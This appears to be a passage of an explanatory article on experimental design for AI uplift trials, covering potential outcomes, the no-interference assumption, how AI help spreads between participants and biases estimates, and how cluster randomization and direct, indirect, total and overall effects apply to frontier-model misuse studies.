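# Cluster Randomization and Spillover in Team-Based AI Uplift Experiments

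## What an uplift experiment compares and what it assumes

An uplift experiment measures the effect of access to an AI system on what people can do. Researchers randomly assign participants to conditions called arms. Participants in one arm can use the system, while those in another work without it. The researchers then compare how well the arms do the same task, and the difference is the uplift. Some of these experiments ask whether AI makes programmers or lawyers more productive. Others ask whether it would help someone cause serious harm, and their results are relevant to how a company releases a model.

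Uplift experiments are randomized controlled trials, which work best when participants don't interact, but people in laboratories and offices usually do. If someone with AI access passes an answer to a colleague without it, the colleague's score rises and the measured uplift falls. Researchers can respond with cluster randomization, assigning whole groups, such as teams or laboratories, to an arm. Teammates then work under the same conditions, but there are fewer independent units to compare, and most uplift experiments are already small.

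### Arms and decisions

*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) defines a human uplift study as measuring how access to a language model changes people's performance relative to a counterfactual, meaning what the same people would have achieved otherwise. In safety testing, the counterfactual is usually what they would achieve using the internet. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, notes that some developers limit this to online resources available in 2023, because search engines now return AI-written answers, so a control group with ordinary internet access is no longer free of AI.

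*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes an uplift trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five laboratory tasks over eight weeks. One arm had the internet, and the other had the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants worked independently and could read online forums but not post to them, which removed one way of getting help from other people.

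Developers' own trials tend to be much smaller. Anthropic reported one in the April 2026 system card (the safety document that accompanies a model) for its model Claude Mythos Preview. Biologists with PhD-level training had 16 hours to write a demanding laboratory protocol. Six had only the internet and served as the control arm, ten had the older Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve had Mythos Preview. Graders counted errors that would each make the procedure fail, out of a possible 18. Protocols written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 such errors, against 6.6 with Opus 4.6, and were significantly better than those from the control arm. They still fell well short of Anthropic's benchmark for a notable result, an average below 1.8. Because the control arm had only six people, one participant who got outside help would make up a sixth of it.

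Uplift results inform decisions about a model's safeguards but do not settle them alone. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, Anthropic considers uplift trials alongside automated tests, outside assessments and red teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help from a model. It then judges whether the model has crossed capability thresholds and chooses safeguards accordingly. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed its higher biological threshold. It could not be confident about whether the model had crossed the lower one, but applied filters and access controls anyway.

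An inconclusive result can also lead to stricter safeguards. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because its evaluations, including an uplift trial, could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold, according to the model's *System card* (2025). The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) reports that the trial had groups of eight to ten people and lists no such trial at six other developers.

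Anthropic does not run these trials for every model. In its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic said it may skip them for models that do not advance the frontier, since the results would be unlikely to change its risk assessment. The trials that do take place are therefore more likely to be ones where the answer matters. In those trials, an estimate that is too low is the dangerous error because it makes a model look safer than it is.

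### Potential outcomes

Each participant *i* has two potential outcomes: Yᵢ(1), the score that person would get with AI, and Yᵢ(0), the score without it. The effect on that person is Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0), and the usual target is the average of these effects over everyone in the study. Nobody can observe both scores for the same person on the same occasion, so an experiment reveals only half of the full table of potential outcomes (*A First Course in Causal Inference*, 2023).

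Here is such a table for six invented people in two teams of three, with scores out of 100. Researchers randomly drew three of the six to receive AI. Parentheses mark the scores they cannot observe with this draw. The discussion of interference below uses the last column.

| Participant | Team | Score without AI | Score with AI | Arm drawn | Observed score | Observed score if help spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
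| Ana | 1 | (30) | 60 | AI | 60 | 60 |
| Ben | 1 | (45) | 60 | AI | 60 | 60 |
| Carla | 1 | 60 | (75) | No AI | 60 | 70 |
| Dev | 2 | 30 | (45) | No AI | 30 | 40 |
| Emma | 2 | 45 | (75) | No AI | 45 | 55 |
| Finn | 2 | (60) | 75 | AI | 75 | 75 |

Across the whole table, the average score is 45 without AI and 65 with it, so the true average effect is 20 points. The researchers see only one of each person's two scores. In this draw, the AI arm averages 65 and the control arm averages 45, so their estimate is also exactly 20 points.

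That was luck, because the estimate ranges from 0 to 40 across the 20 ways to choose three people out of six. But its average over all 20 draws is exactly 20, the true average effect, which makes the estimate unbiased. The statistician Jerzy Neyman proved the general result for experiments that randomly assign a fixed number of units to each arm, as *Neyman Meets Causal Machine Learning* (2024) recounts. The proof does not need the effect to be the same for everyone.

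Random assignment keeps the choice of who uses AI from biasing the comparison. *A First Course in Causal Inference* shows how this bias can arise by simulating 500 patients and a treatment that harms them by about 0.5 points on average. When a doctor with perfect foresight treats only the patients who will benefit, the treated patients score 2.17 points higher than the rest. Assigning treatment by coin flip instead gives a difference of −0.55 points, close to the true average effect. An uplift study that let participants choose whether to use AI would risk a similar bias, because those who benefit most might be more likely to choose it.

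### The no-interference assumption

The table has a hidden premise. It gives each person one score with AI and one without, as if nobody else's arm made any difference. This is the no-interference assumption: a participant's outcome does not depend on which arm other participants are assigned to. Neyman's set-up relied on it without stating it, as Donald Rubin later pointed out. Rubin joined it to a further requirement, that the treatment come in only one version, and named the pair the stable unit treatment value assumption, or SUTVA. (Language models strain the further requirement as well, since a provider can update a model halfway through a study.)

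Now suppose teammates talk, and anyone without AI who has at least one teammate with AI learns enough to score 10 points more. People who have AI themselves gain nothing extra. Carla's score without AI is now 60 if her teammates also lack it and 70 if Ana or Ben has it, so a single number in the "Score without AI" column can no longer describe her.

The last column of the table shows what the researchers would observe. The AI arm still averages 65, but the control arm has risen from 45 to 55, so the estimate drops from 20 to 10. Giving AI to all six people rather than to none would still raise the average by 20.

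This time the errors do not cancel out across draws. In 18 of the 20 possible draws, each team contains people from both arms, so every control participant has a teammate with AI, and this lowers the estimate by 10 points. The average over all the draws is therefore 11, which is 9 points too low. Recruiting more people in the same way would make the estimate steadier but leave most of that gap in place. The other two draws avoid the loss because one whole team gets AI and the other gets none. A cluster-randomized experiment allows only draws of this kind.

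*The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) explains that if anyone's assignment can affect anyone else, each of N participants has 2ᴺ potential outcomes instead of two, one for each way of assigning participants to the two arms. No experiment could estimate them all, so researchers have to assume that interference is limited somehow. The strongest such assumption is that there is no interference, which the chapter calls unrealistic in many settings. For example, teaching some students may affect their classmates, which the chapter gives as a reason to assign whole classrooms or schools to the same arm.

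### Spillover and contamination

Paskov and colleagues distinguish two ways a control participant can benefit from AI. Spillover occurs when the effects of AI reach someone indirectly, through conversation, shared strategies or joint work. Contamination occurs when control participants break the rules and use an AI system themselves. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Its example of spillover is an employee who passes AI-generated templates to colleagues in the control arm.

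Both usually shrink the measured uplift, but they affect the reasoning above differently. Suppose Dev secretly opens a chatbot at home, and would have done so whatever arm his teammates were in. His score then doesn't depend on their assignment, so the no-interference assumption still holds. The difference between arms remains an unbiased estimate of the effect of being offered AI when some of those refused it will use it anyway. If Dev instead learns from Finn, the difference can't be interpreted even that way, because Dev's score depends on Finn's assignment.

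The same case can be both contamination and spillover. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* illustrates contamination with a control participant who hears about the AI tool from treated colleagues and starts using it. This is also spillover, because the colleagues' assignment caused the participant to use the tool. A log of who opened a chatbot would record that use but not its cause.

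Researchers can measure contamination, though imperfectly. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports that 31% of control participants left the task page while working, compared with 19% of those who had AI. The researchers found direct evidence of possible AI use for 6% of the control arm and inferred it for another 7% from sudden jumps in word count, for a total of 13%. Both methods covered only people who had left the page, so they would have missed anyone who stayed on it and used AI on a phone, and the true share could well be higher. The researchers kept all participants in their assigned arms and described the resulting estimates as conservative relative to a comparison with a control arm that had no AI access.

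It is harder to say how common these problems are across the field. Paskov and colleagues approached 53 researchers with experience of uplift studies and interviewed 16 of them in July and August 2025. The interviews covered 16 studies, of which 15 were randomized trials with at least two arms. Six concerned biology, and seven concerned some form of worst-case misuse. Samples ranged from under 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Dividing a median-sized sample into teams of three would give fewer than 40 units to assign.

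The paper then rates each difficulty raised in the interviews by how much language models change it. Some are old difficulties that become more frequent or severe, though the usual remedies still largely work. Others hardly existed before language models. Interference, which in the paper includes both spillover and contamination, falls between these two groups because earlier trials faced it too, but the standard remedies are inadequate when the treatment is a language model.

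Their main reason is that anyone can open a chatbot. One interviewee contrasted uplift studies with drug trials, where patients refused the drug are "probably not going to be able to acquire it". *STREAM (ChemBio)* likewise warns that control participants may use a chatbot after hours. Making a study more realistic adds to the difficulty, because weeks in a working laboratory give participants far more chances to talk and to cheat than an afternoon in a supervised room.

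The authors acknowledge that the rating is a judgment rather than a measurement. Two of them assigned the ratings and a third settled disagreements, and the interviews do not show how much bias interference has caused in any study. The argument from availability is also about contamination. It is weaker for spillover, because classmates and co-workers shared what they learned long before language models existed, and education trials have an established solution, which is to assign whole classrooms. Whether that solution works for uplift experiments depends largely on whether enough groups are available.

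### A running example

A hypothetical experiment has 150 participants, close to the size of the novice biology trial and somewhat above the median sample size that Paskov and colleagues found. The participants come from 10 university laboratories, 15 from each. Each laboratory's participants form five teams of three, for a total of 50 teams. Half of the participants will have AI access and half will have only the internet. Everyone receives an individual score, but teammates plan the work together, and people in the same laboratory share equipment and supervisors and eat lunch together.

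Anthropic used a similar arrangement in an exercise for its September 2026 system card, pairing PhD-level biologists with specialists in using language models to see whether such teams could match world-leading experts on a defensive problem in plant disease. All of the teams had AI, so the exercise did not measure uplift, but a version with a control arm would face the same questions as the example above.

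Suppose the researchers give AI to 75 of the 150 people at random, ignoring teams. About 38 of the 50 teams will then contain members of both arms, and about three in four control participants will have at least one teammate with AI. Each participant has two potential outcomes if only their own assignment affects them, eight if their teammates' assignments also do, and 32,768 if the assignments of everyone in the laboratory do.

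Randomly selecting 25 whole teams instead would prevent mixed teams, but teams in the same laboratory could still talk to each other. Selecting five whole laboratories would address that too, but the experiment would then have only ten units. Participants from the same laboratory also tend to score alike because they have had the same training, so 15 of them provide less information than 15 unrelated participants would.

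## How AI help spreads between participants and biases the result

In the running example, randomizing individuals would leave most control participants with at least one teammate who has AI. The size of the resulting bias depends on what the AI users share and with whom.

An appendix to *STREAM (ChemBio)* lists problems specific to uplift studies, based on interviews with people who have run them. The entries relevant to spread concern participants who know each other, share a room or use the same equipment. Other entries cover separate problems. Harmless tasks may be poor stand-ins for dangerous ones, and AI users sometimes forget that they are also allowed to search the internet. A training session on chatbots may also teach the AI arm some biology, which would inflate the measured uplift even if participants never talked to each other.

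### Routes between participants

AI help spreads most plainly through joint work. For example, Ana has AI access and her teammate Carla does not. While their team is planning an experiment, Ana asks the model what order to do the steps in and copies its answer into the shared plan, which Carla then follows. Carla has not used a chatbot and may not know where the order came from, but her score now includes some of the AI's help. A check for cheating would find nothing, because she has broken no rule.

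Teammates may affect each other even when they don't share answers. *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2026) reports two randomized experiments in which exposure to AI changed how human teammates talked to one another, what they paid attention to and how they got along. These changes appeared across different tasks and with AI of different quality. Even if the changes don't raise anyone's score, a control participant on a mixed team doesn't work as she would on a team without AI, which is the situation the control arm is supposed to represent.

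AI help can also reach control participants outside joint work. A control participant who is stuck might ask a friend in the AI arm, who shows her the protocol that the model wrote. The interviewees in *STREAM (ChemBio)* thought this kind of cheating more likely when participants come from one organization or already know each other. Practical constraints lead some researchers to recruit such people, for example their own employees. Researchers also pay bonuses because the people they are trying to imitate would be highly motivated, but a bonus at each milestone also gives control participants a reason to ask for help.

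A method learned from the model can spread more usefully than a single answer because it applies to many tasks. Suppose an AI user learns from the model how to notice early that a step has failed. People at neighbouring benches copy her, and a few weeks later the whole laboratory works that way. Paskov and colleagues name classrooms, laboratories, workplaces and training programmes as places where the risk of spillover is high, because people there routinely exchange information. In the running example, a method could easily reach teams in the same laboratory that have no AI user.

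AI users can also make control participants do worse. Laboratories share expensive instruments, and if AI users reach the stage that needs one sooner, they can take the available bookings and leave control participants waiting. Bonuses can also harm control participants if people have to compete for them, as with a prize for the ten best protocols rather than a payment to everyone who reaches a milestone. The better the AI users do, the smaller a control participant's chance of winning, and some may stop trying. However, competition also gives AI users less reason to help control participants, which should reduce the spread of AI help.

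Participants can also damage each other's work by accident. In an example from *STREAM (ChemBio)*, one participant contaminates a laboratory hood, an enclosed workspace with controlled airflow, and spoils the samples of people who use it afterwards. This is spillover only if the first participant's arm made the accident more or less likely. AI could make it less likely by teaching good technique, or more likely by helping a novice reach a delicate step he would never have reached alone.

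### The size and direction of the bias

Let B be the average score when nobody has AI, and let T be the effect of AI on the people who have it. Some share of that effect, s, also reaches the control arm. This share is the dilution. The AI arm then averages B + T, the control arm averages B + sT, and the difference between them is

(B + T) − (B + sT) = (1 − s)T.

Suppose AI raises the chance of completing a task from 20% to 40%, so T is 20 percentage points. If a quarter of that gain spreads to the control arm, the control arm's success rate rises by 5 points to 25%, and the researchers measure a gain of 15 points instead of 20.

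Because s is an average, a dilution of one quarter could mean that every control participant gets a quarter of the benefit or that one in four gets all of it. In the running example, about three in four control participants have a teammate with AI, so the dilution would be one quarter if each of them got a third of the effect. That much spillover seems plausible among people who plan their work together.

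Researchers cannot calculate the true effect from the two success rates alone. They also need to know s, the fraction of the effect lost to dilution. A measured gain of 15 percentage points could reflect a true effect of 15 points with no dilution, 20 points with a dilution of one quarter, or 30 points with a dilution of one half.

The formula assumes that spread helps the control arm and does not affect the AI users. If that assumption is wrong, the error can change size or even direction. Each row of this table starts from the same invented case, in which AI would raise a lone user's success rate from 20% to 40%.

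| What happens between participants | AI arm | Control arm | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 20% | 20 points |
| A quarter of the gain reaches controls | 40% | 25% | 15 points |
| AI users crowd controls out of shared equipment | 40% | 15% | 25 points |
| AI users help each other | 50% | 20% | 30 points |
| A contaminated hood costs each arm 5 points | 35% | 15% | 20 points |

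Competition inflates the estimate because the control arm does worse than it would have done in a study without AI. In an extreme case, the whole measured gain can come from competition. Suppose success requires a session on an instrument, and there are only 45 sessions for the 150 participants. Without AI, the participants would use all 45 sessions, and 30% of them would succeed. If half of them have AI, the AI users get to the instrument first and take 30 sessions, which leaves 15 for the controls. The arms then have success rates of 40% and 20%, as in the first row of the table. Yet giving AI to everyone would still produce 45 successes, because there are only 45 sessions. An attacker with his own laboratory would not have to compete for sessions, so the 20-point difference would be a poor measure of how much AI could help him.

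Sharing among AI users is harder to call a bias, because comparing outputs, catching each other's mistakes and swapping prompts that worked are real benefits of AI. But the resulting 30-point gain applies to people surrounded by other users, while a lone user would gain 20. A design like the one in *The Cybernetic Teammate* can estimate AI's effect separately for people working alone and people working together. Researchers randomly assigned 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble to work with or without AI, and either alone or with a colleague. Individuals with AI did as well as teams without it.

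Randomizing individuals within teams gives neither. In the running example, an AI user would have on average one teammate with AI and one without, so the AI arm would mostly consist of people in teams where only some members have AI. It's hard to think of a threat like that, since a malicious group would presumably give all its members access and a lone attacker would have no teammates.

The contaminated hood leaves the gap at 20 points because it harms both arms equally. In practice it may harm one arm more, for example if AI users depend more on the hood because they get further in the protocol. Several of these effects can also occur in the same study. If leaked AI help raises the control arm's result by 5 points and crowding lowers it by 5, the measured gain is correct only because the two effects happen to cancel.

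### False reassurance in misuse studies

Productivity researchers often call an estimate conservative when some of AI's benefit has leaked to the control arm and diluted the measured effect. If AI still looks useful, it is probably at least as useful as estimated. In a misuse study, a diluted estimate is not reassuring, because the dangerous error is to underestimate the effect.

Suppose a developer has decided to strengthen its safeguards if a model raises the success rate by 18 points or more. The true effect of 20 points would meet that threshold, but the measured effect of 15 would not. Expressing the result as a ratio doesn't remove the bias, because AI actually doubles the success rate but the measured ratio would be 1.6.

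Dilution also makes an effect harder to detect. Suppose each arm has 75 people who succeed or fail independently. If the true success rates are 40% with the model and 20% in the control arm, the study has about a 78% chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level. If leaked help raises the control rate to 25%, the chance drops to about 51%. A developer could then report that it found no significant uplift even though the model was quite helpful, because participants shared that help with the control arm.

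Whether leaked help belongs in the baseline depends on the decision the experiment is meant to inform. If the decision is whether one more person should get access to a model, the baseline can reasonably include leaked help, because a real novice without access may well have a friend who has it. But if a developer is deciding whether to release a new model, keeping it back means the friend doesn't have it either. The control arm should then show what people can do without the new model, and any help that leaks from the model sets the baseline too high.

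Some thresholds avoid the problem because they do not depend on the control arm. Anthropic's benchmark in the Mythos Preview trial, for example, concerned only the errors in protocols written with AI, so AI help that reached the control arm would not change them. But a score without a comparison cannot show how much the model contributed. In a laboratory trial, spoiled samples and queues could also affect the score and make AI users look less capable than they are.

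If competition inflates the measured uplift, the overestimate can also do harm, because a developer may restrict a model that is less dangerous than it appears and legitimate users lose some of its benefits. In safety testing, an overestimate is usually easier to correct than an underestimate, since a developer can relax a safeguard later but cannot take back help that people have already received.

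### Evidence from workplaces

Trials in companies give some idea of how AI use and its benefits spread, although the ones described here do not estimate s. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) studied 7,137 workers at 66 large firms. Half of the workers received Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into their email, document and meeting software. Over six months, those with access spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email, compared with a starting average of 11.7, but their time in meetings hardly changed. The researchers suggest this is because people can reorganize their inbox on their own but need colleagues' agreement to change a meeting.

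Firms could buy only 300 Copilot licences each at the time, so the median worker had one close coworker with Copilot, or 11.9% of their close coworkers. Dillon and colleagues identified close coworkers from emails, meetings and shared documents, then split the sample at that median to see whether the effect of having Copilot depended on how many coworkers also had it. Copilot saved workers 1.4 hours of email a week in the group with more licensed coworkers and 1.2 hours in the other. Workers with Copilot finished documents with several contributors 54 hours sooner in the first group and 18 hours sooner in the second. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant for these or the other outcomes.

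This comparison does not rule out help spreading between coworkers. The measured effect should shrink as the number of licences rises if unlicensed workers learn from licensed coworkers, but grow if licensed coworkers get more out of Copilot together. Both could be happening at once and cancelling out. The contrast between the groups was also modest, since even in the group with more licences an average of only 37% of coworkers had access, and the researchers acknowledge that they may have been unable to detect team-level effects.

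The findings on meetings suggest another way that a trial can underestimate AI. If the largest gains come when a whole team reorganizes its work around the tool, a trial that scatters a few licences across many teams will miss them, even if no help reaches the control arm.

Microsoft ended a trial of GitHub Copilot earlier than planned, in April 2023, because control participants were asking for access. The trial had begun in September 2022 and assigned 616 developers individually and another 1,130 in teams, which averaged 6.2 people. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) analysed it together with trials at two other companies in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, covering 4,867 software developers in total. The trials used an early version of Copilot, which suggested code as a developer typed. Combining the trials, they estimate that using Copilot increased completed pull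 requests, which are proposed changes to a code base, by 26%, with a standard error of 10 percentage points.

Only ten control participants at Microsoft had started using Copilot before then, according to an online appendix by Cui and colleagues. The pressure to widen access therefore mattered far more than the contamination. That pressure may have had sources other than colleagues in the AI arm. ChatGPT came out during the trial and made AI tools famous, and some teams wanted Copilot because they were working on AI products, according to the appendix.

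The main estimate for Microsoft combines developers assigned individually with those assigned in teams. Comparing the two groups might have hinted at how much teammates share, but the combined estimate is a 27% increase with a standard error of 13 points, so separate estimates would probably have been too imprecise to tell apart.

The link between colleagues was stronger in Microsoft's later data. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) tracked which of the company's engineers tried Copilot CLI, a tool that carries out programming tasks from typed commands, between January and April 2026. They compared engineers whose colleagues had used it in the previous two weeks with engineers whose colleagues had not. The odds of trying it for the first time in a given week were 54% higher when at least a quarter of an engineer's regular code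 reviewers had used it, and 82% higher when the engineer's manager had. The largest difference was 216%, when more than a quarter of the engineers under the same manager's manager had used it.

These figures are observational because nobody randomized colleagues' use of the tools. Murphy-Hill and colleagues compared engineers within the same week and division and adjusted for seniority and earlier coding activity. But people in the same part of a company also share projects and management instructions, which could lead them to adopt a tool at the same time without influencing each other. The figures also cover only who tries a tool, and a colleague who tries it may not benefit from it.

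The Microsoft 365 trial found a much weaker relationship. Among workers with a licence, having the median share of licensed coworkers rather than none predicted an increase of only 0.65 percentage points in the share of weeks they used Copilot. These workers already had the tool, so coworkers could influence only how often they used it. Coworkers may matter more when someone is deciding whether to try a tool at all, which is closer to the situation of a control participant tempted to break the rules.

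AI help may spread partly because people seek out colleagues who have AI. HCL Review's *Grounded GenAI Rewires Work* (2026) summarizes a randomized experiment with 316 employees in 42 teams. Access to an AI system customized with the firm's own knowledge made employees more central in knowledge-sharing networks, and specialists in particular were sought out by others. If the same happened in an uplift study, control participants who got stuck would ask the AI users first.

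### Evidence from classrooms

In *Guidance Over Adoption*, Gallegos (2026) built an AI study assistant for an econometrics course in Chile and ran two randomized trials across the course's seven sections, with 303 students in the first analysis and 289 in the second. Before the midterm, a third of the students received emails encouraging them to use the assistant. Gallegos expected students to share, so he kept this group small to limit contamination of the control arm. Treating only a third of participants in the running example would reduce the share of control participants with an AI user on their team from about 75% to 56%. The emails increased reported use by 11 percentage points but did not improve midterm results.

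Before the final exam, about half of the students received different emails, which explained how to use the assistant as a tutor and included prompts to copy. These students scored 0.21 standard deviations higher than the control arm and were 12 percentage points more likely to pass. University rules required that everyone have access to the assistant, so the two arms differed only in the advice they got.

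The part of the treatment that improved results was a few emails' worth of advice, which a student could forward in seconds. Gallegos therefore asked students whether they had passed the prompts on, and counted anyone who got the advice from a classmate as exposed to it. If students did share it, the 0.21 underestimates how much the advice helped compared with hearing none of it.

Neither trial shows whether students start using AI because they see others doing so. *AI Adoption Spillovers*, a trial registered for May and June 2026, seats students randomly at 131 workstations across four campuses. It mainly examines whether students become more likely to use AI during a test when more peers sit in front of them, or when more of those peers use AI. Because students cannot choose to sit with friends who have similar habits, a link between neighbours' AI use would be much better evidence of influence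 than the patterns at Microsoft. But the main analysis covers sessions that endorse AI use, and people may be slower to copy a neighbour when the rules forbid AI.

### How closely these settings resemble a misuse study

Some features of a misuse study should make help spread more easily than it does in an office. All the participants attempt the same task, so an answer that works for one will work for the others, whereas two programmers at Microsoft rarely need to write the same code. A current chatbot can also write out a whole protocol, which someone can photograph or read aloud, while the Copilot of 2022 completed code inside an editor and left its user with little to share.

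Other features of uplift studies should slow the spread of AI help between participants. Researchers generally try to stop participants from sharing what they learn, while companies want employees to share it. The biologists in Anthropic's Mythos Preview trial also had far less time than office workers, who spend months together, and participants in the novice biology trial worked independently.

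The outcomes also differ in that time spent on email and the number of pull requests can improve gradually, whereas a laboratory protocol often fails because of one mistake. A brief conversation at lunch could transfer most of the AI's benefit by correcting that mistake, or none of it if the advice concerned a different step. Dilution in a laboratory study could therefore vary greatly between teams, even if it were modest on average.

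A designer cannot take a value of s directly from these workplaces and classrooms. Better records from uplift studies would help, but *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* points out that existing reporting frameworks neglect spillover. It seems reasonable to assume that s is close to zero for a short task that people do alone in a supervised room. For mixed teams that work side by side for weeks, a developer who wants to rely on a small measured gain should check whether its conclusion would still hold if s were one half. The true effect would then be twice the measured one.

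## Choosing the effect to estimate

The dilution formula assumes a single true effect, T, and subtracts the share that leaks to the control arm. When people affect each other, there can be several effects. A novice with the only chatbot on her team may gain less than one whose teammates also have it, and people who work with an AI user may gain something without having AI themselves. Sharing that biases an estimate of one of these effects can be part of another, so designers need to choose which effect to estimate before deciding which kinds of sharing to prevent.

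### Who affects whom

Without interference, participant i's outcome depends only on i's own assignment, zᵢ, which is 1 with AI and 0 without. With interference, it also depends on everyone else's assignments, z₋ᵢ, so the outcome is Yᵢ(zᵢ, z₋ᵢ). In the running example, z₋ᵢ is a list of 149 ones and zeros.

The list is shorter under partial interference, the assumption that participants affect others in their own cluster but nobody outside it. *Designs for Vaccine Studies* explains its use for infectious diseases, where vaccinating one person can also protect others in the same group. If the clusters in the running example are teams, only two of the 149 entries matter. The assumption fails if a participant shares a useful protocol with another team at lunch, and the researchers would then have to treat the whole laboratory as the cluster.

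Researchers can simplify further with an exposure mapping, a rule that takes the full list of assignments and facts about a participant, such as who her teammates are, and returns a short description of what she was exposed to. *Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference* (Aronow and Samii, 2013) develops a general method for estimating effects this way and applies it to an anti-conflict programme in schools, which could influence students directly or through friends who took part.

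A simple mapping for the running example uses the participant's own assignment, a, and the number of people on the team who have AI, c, including the participant. The outcome is Yᵢ(a, c), and there are six possible exposures instead of eight. Carla, from the first table of potential outcomes, scores 60 under (0, 0), 70 under (0, 1) or (0, 2), and 75 whenever she has AI.

Choosing a mapping takes judgment about how help spreads. Aronow and Samii note that a mapping could allow for every kind of interference by giving each person a different exposure under each assignment, but researchers would then have no meaningful way to estimate average effects. A mapping can also be too simple. *Maternal and child health intervention to promote behaviour change*, a trial in Honduran villages, assumed that people's outcomes could depend on whether their own household was treated and on the proportion of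 treated households in the village, but not on which other households were treated. For AI and teams, the same assumption would mean that it doesn't matter whether the chatbot goes to the most experienced member or the least.

If an exposure mapping leaves out a real spillover route, its labels are misleading. Suppose teams in the same laboratory help each other. A participant with exposure (0, 0) has no AI on her team but may have learned from a team that does, which would make the baseline too high. *Causal inference with misspecified exposure mappings* (2021) points out that the ordinary comparison of AI with no AI also relies on a mapping, which uses only the participant's own assignment. The paper argues that researchers can use exposures to define the effect they want without assuming that the exposures capture every route. But the estimate then averages over the assignments that other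 teams could have drawn, so it may not apply to a study in which more or fewer people have AI.

The design determines how many people get each exposure. If the researchers give AI to 75 of the 150 participants at random, about 18 people will be on teams where everyone has it and about 18 on teams where nobody does. Comparing those two kinds of team would use only a quarter of the sample. Giving AI to 25 whole teams would put all 150 people into the comparison but leave no mixed teams to study. Aronow and Samii's method cannot estimate the effect of an exposure for people who had no chance of receiving it.

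### Four effects from one table

In 2008 the statisticians Michael Hudgens and Elizabeth Halloran defined four effects for groups whose members influence each other: direct, indirect, total and overall. Researchers mostly use them to study vaccines, but they work equally well for AI. This table gives invented individual success rates for teams of three in which zero, one or all members have AI.

| Team members with AI | Success rate, members with AI | Success rate, members without AI | Average across the team |
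|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20% | 20% |
| One | 40% | 25% | 30% |
| All three | 50% | – | 50% |

Comparing teams that have one AI user with teams that have none gives all four effects.

| Effect | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The AI user against her own teammates | 40 − 25 = 15 points |
| Indirect | The AI user's teammates against people on teams without AI | 25 − 20 = 5 points |
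| Total | The AI user against people on teams without AI | 40 − 20 = 20 points |
| Overall | Everyone on teams with one AI user against everyone on teams without AI | 30 − 20 = 10 points |

The total effect is the sum of the direct and indirect effects. The overall effect is the average effect across the whole team. If one member gains 20 points and two gain 5 each, the overall effect is 10 points.

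The direct effect of 15 points equals the diluted estimate in the earlier example, where a quarter of a 20-point gain reached the control arm. An experiment that gave AI to one randomly chosen member of each team would estimate this direct effect without bias, but it would be a mistake to report it as the total effect.

When all three members have AI, the total and overall effects are both 30 points. Nobody on the team lacks AI, so there is no direct or indirect effect to calculate. A trial that assigns whole teams can estimate the 30 points, but it cannot show how much comes from people's own chatbots and how much from their teammates'.

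In small teams, the direct effect combines the effect of one's own access with the effect of a difference in teammates' access. If only one member has AI, she has no teammate with AI, while each of the others has one. *Causal Estimands for Analyses of Averted and Avertible Outcomes* defines the effects for large groups, where one person's assignment hardly changes the proportion treated, whereas in a team of three it changes that proportion by a third.

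All of this requires individual scores. If a team submits one product and every member receives its score, AI users always score the same as their teammates. The direct effect is then zero no matter how capable the model is, so the informative comparison is between teams.

### Matching the effect to the question

The table doesn't cover people who work alone. The 40% success rate is for someone with two teammates, who may have helped her plan or slowed her down. To estimate how much AI would help a person acting alone, researchers need participants who work alone, with and without AI.

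When only one member of a group has an account, the overall effect of 10 points describes the average member. But a malicious group may need only one of its members to succeed. If teammates succeeded or failed independently, the chance of at least one success would rise from 49% without AI to 66% with one user, a gain of 17 points. With three users it would be 88%. Teammates' results are unlikely to be independent, so researchers interested in this outcome should record whether each team had at least one success rather than calculate the chance from individual rates.

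If everyone in the group has access, the relevant figure is the overall effect of 30 points. A trial can estimate it by comparing teams where everyone has AI with teams where no one does.

The question is harder when access is common in the population. The overall effect is the difference between that population's outcomes with the model and without it, but if methods spread through a whole profession, the profession is a single cluster with no other to compare it with. An experiment on small teams captures only the part of the effect that stays within them. Banning one user removes only the direct effect at the prevailing level of access, because that user can still ask friends who have access.

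Researchers have good reason to treat sharing as bias when the control arm represents a world without the model. The amount of sharing also depends on incidental features of a study, such as room layout and the proportion of participants with AI. Two studies of the same model could report different direct effects because of these features alone.

The opposing argument is that people normally share with teammates, so a study that isolates its participants measures an artificial way of working. A company that buys 50 licences also benefits from what those 50 people teach their colleagues. Similarly, a trial that kept teammates from sharing could underestimate what a malicious team would achieve.

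These arguments are usually about different people, so they conflict less than they seem to. AI users on the same team would share with each other in real life, but a control participant couldn't copy from the AI arm in a world without the model. Researchers can therefore let teammates talk freely and still try to keep the arms separate. The Honduran trial could estimate direct, total and spillover effects, and the researchers focused on the total effect, which compares people who received the programme with people in villages without it.

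People may still disagree about which effect to estimate when nobody knows whether the likely attacker works alone. In the table, a developer with a threshold of 25 points would act on the gain for a fully equipped team (30 points) but not on the gain for a sole user (20 points). AI could also add more for a lone novice than for a team, because teammates can supply knowledge that the novice would need AI for, so testing fully equipped teams is not necessarily the cautious choice. The developer should name its chosen effect before seeing any results, because the figures in this example range from 5 to 30 points and it could otherwise pick a convenient one afterwards.

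### What AI adds to individuals and to teams

*The Cybernetic Teammate*, by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, tested whether AI helps people more when they work alone than in pairs. Professionals at Procter & Gamble worked in one-day virtual workshops between May and July 2024, either alone or in pairs of one commercial specialist and one research specialist. Each person or pair developed one proposal for their own business unit. Some used a tool built on GPT-4, after an hour of training on how to prompt it. Experts who did not know each proposal's condition rated the 550 proposals for quality.

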